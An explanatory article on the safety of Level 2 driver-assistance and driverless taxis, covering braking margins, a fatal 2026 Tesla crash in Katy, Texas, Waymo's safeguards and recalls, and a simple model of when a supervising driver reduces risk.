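A car approaching a red light at 40 mph and braking gently, at 3 m/s², should start slowing about 53 metres before the line. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 50 metres to stop. That leaves about 3.6 metres, or a fifth of a second, between the point where the car should begin braking and the last point where the driver can start to respond and still stop in time. Someone driving by hand would have braked at the usual place, but someone supervising the car uses up that margin waiting to see whether it will brake.

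Careful drivers can avoid this problem by braking early whenever they have any doubt, but they will then interrupt the car at many lights it would have handled. A car that has stopped at the line and then sets off on red is easier to stop in time. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it would move about 3 metres before a driver with the same response brought it to a halt. A sudden swerve into an oncoming lane leaves much less room to correct the car, and NHTSA notes that some cars did this with little warning.

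This investigation was at the preliminary stage when it opened, and no outcome had emerged by December 2026.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street in Katy, near Houston. The street ends at a junction where all traffic must turn right, but the car went straight on, crossed part of a driveway and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver, a 44-year-old man, had minor injuries.

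Before a Tesla hit a house in a fatal Texas crash, its driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account based on data from the car. The car was doing more than 70 mph where the limit was 30, so it had over five times the energy it would have had at the limit. Early accounts blamed the automation, and The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* reports that the driver told police he had engaged Autopilot.

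The reason he pressed the pedal is unknown. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that he said he had been changing the music and "passed out". It also reports that nobody touched the brake in the final minutes. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July, and the woman's family is suing him and Tesla. Engadget also states that the acceleration disabled FSD, but the NTSB's account leaves open whether the system was still steering. The board's final report is due 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*.

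In San Antonio and Philadelphia, the drivers did nothing when their cars failed. In Katy, the evidence suggests that the car was driving along a quiet street until the driver overrode it, with fatal results. Level 2 systems let drivers override them because the driver is supposed to know better, and usually does. A driver may need full power to get clear of a truck, for example. But the same rule also lets a driver who has fainted with a foot on the pedal override the system.

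Drivers are also known to press the wrong pedal. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* reports that on 4 December 2026 NHTSA turned down a petition to recall some 2.2 million older Teslas over claims that they accelerated by themselves, finding that driver error was the likely cause. That decision covers cars built up to 2023, so it does not settle what happened in Katy. A car could refuse full acceleration towards the end of a 30 mph street, at least for a second or two, which would probably do harm in few emergencies.

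### What takes the driver's place in a Waymo

A driverless taxi has to do everything that the driver of a Level 2 car does, including noticing when something has gone wrong. Waymo uses four substitutes for the driver, none of which is the map.

One difference is that the taxis have overlapping sensors. They carry cameras, radar and lidar, and any one of these may be enough to reveal an obstacle, whereas the Mach-E needed its radar and camera to agree before emergency braking. If each of three sensors misses one obstacle in 100, and the misses are independent, all three miss only one in a million. But heavy rain weakens several sensors at once, so the misses are not fully independent. If a shared cause defeats all three for one obstacle in 1,000, the combined miss rate rises to about one in 1,000. Using different types of sensor therefore helps much more than adding copies of the same one.

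Another is a stop that the car makes on its own, as a driverless taxi must whenever it can't go on. This can go badly wrong, as it did in San Francisco in October 2023, when a driverless taxi from GM's Cruise service, which has since closed, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. Pulling over was the standard manoeuvre, but the car had misunderstood what had happened.

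Waymo also restricts where its taxis go, and can change these limits for the whole fleet at once. Unlike a Level 2 car with a geofence, a driverless taxi doesn't leave its area at all.

Finally, the car can ask a person for help. Waymo's remote staff look at the camera pictures and answer questions, such as which way to go round an obstruction, while the car stays in control of the driving. This works for a stuck taxi that has time to wait, but not for a car that will reach a stalled vehicle in four seconds. Remote help can also be overloaded. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many taxis asked for confirmation at dark traffic lights at the same time, and some blocked the road while they waited.

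### The safety record without a driver

The best published evidence on the safety of driverless taxis is favourable. A comparison by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel up to January of that year. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt.

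*Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) repeats a later figure of 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, which comes from Waymo and has not been peer reviewed.

These comparisons avoid the worst flaw in Ford's record of a billion hands-free miles. Nobody switches a Waymo off when the driving gets difficult, so its record includes the difficult parts of every trip. The comparisons are also with people driving in the same cities rather than on all American roads.

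Caution is still warranted, partly because Waymo's employees did the study, though other researchers can check the crash reports. The human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers in old cars, so doing better than it doesn't prove that the taxis are safer than a sober, alert driver in a new one. The taxis also haven't driven far enough for the study to show much about deaths. At roughly the US average of 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a fleet would be expected to have 0.7 fatal crashes in 56.7 million miles, and would have none about half the time.

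The study covers ordinary streets, which is its main limit as evidence about highway driving. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

### Closed ramps and school buses

Waymo's taxis soon had trouble on freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 taxis (TechSpot, *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*, 2026) because they could enter closed construction zones at speed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports 13 cases in which taxis drove past ramp closure signs into these zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it prepared new software.

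Stored maps tend to miss changes such as work zones. Most human drivers would have read the sign, but the taxis, despite their excellent sensors and detailed map, kept going, apparently without detecting anything wrong. The failure was silent, and nobody on board was responsible for noticing it.

Waymo's trouble with school buses has lasted longer. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo's taxis have repeatedly driven past. Waymo finished installing a software fix by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall for it on 10 December. Most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier investigation happened after 17 November, according to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the fix was adequate.

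An update reaches every taxi within weeks, and no campaign could retrain every human driver that quickly. But as the school-bus case shows, when an update does not work, every taxi keeps making the same mistake, and the company may learn of it only from bus cameras and bystanders.

### When a driver makes the car safer

Let f be the chance that the automation fails dangerously on a trip, c the share of those failures that the car detects and handles by itself, and m the share of the rest that the driver misses. People also cause crashes by intervening wrongly, as in Katy, at some rate h. With a driver, the chance of a dangerous outcome on a trip is about

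f(1 − c)m + h

Without one it is f(1 − c). The driver makes the car safer only if

f(1 − c)(1 − m) > h

The figures below are invented. Suppose drivers miss half of the failures they are left to catch and cause a dangerous outcome themselves once in 100,000 trips.

| Failures the car does not handle | With a driver | Without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 51 in 100,000 trips | 100 in 100,000 trips |
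| 1 trip in 100,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 trip in 1 million | 1.05 in 100,000 | 0.1 in 100,000 |

In the first row even a mediocre driver prevents about half of the harm. In the last, the driver causes nearly all of it.

A stored map can lower f, by supplying the curve of a bend, or raise it, by showing a closed ramp as open. It doesn't directly affect whether the car detects its own mistakes. The Mach-E, which had a map, did not detect a stopped car in time, and the Teslas, which had none, did not detect that their cameras could no longer see. Both need a driver because they can miss their own failures. Waymo's taxis also miss some of theirs, but a car can operate without a driver if it leaves so few dangerous failures uncaught that a person would add little. Waymo has good evidence of this for city streets but not yet for freeways.

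Tesla is now taking the same approach. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit will examine how Tesla certified a car without manual controls under the federal safety standards, including whether it treated some standards as not applicable. In October, NHTSA took up a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.
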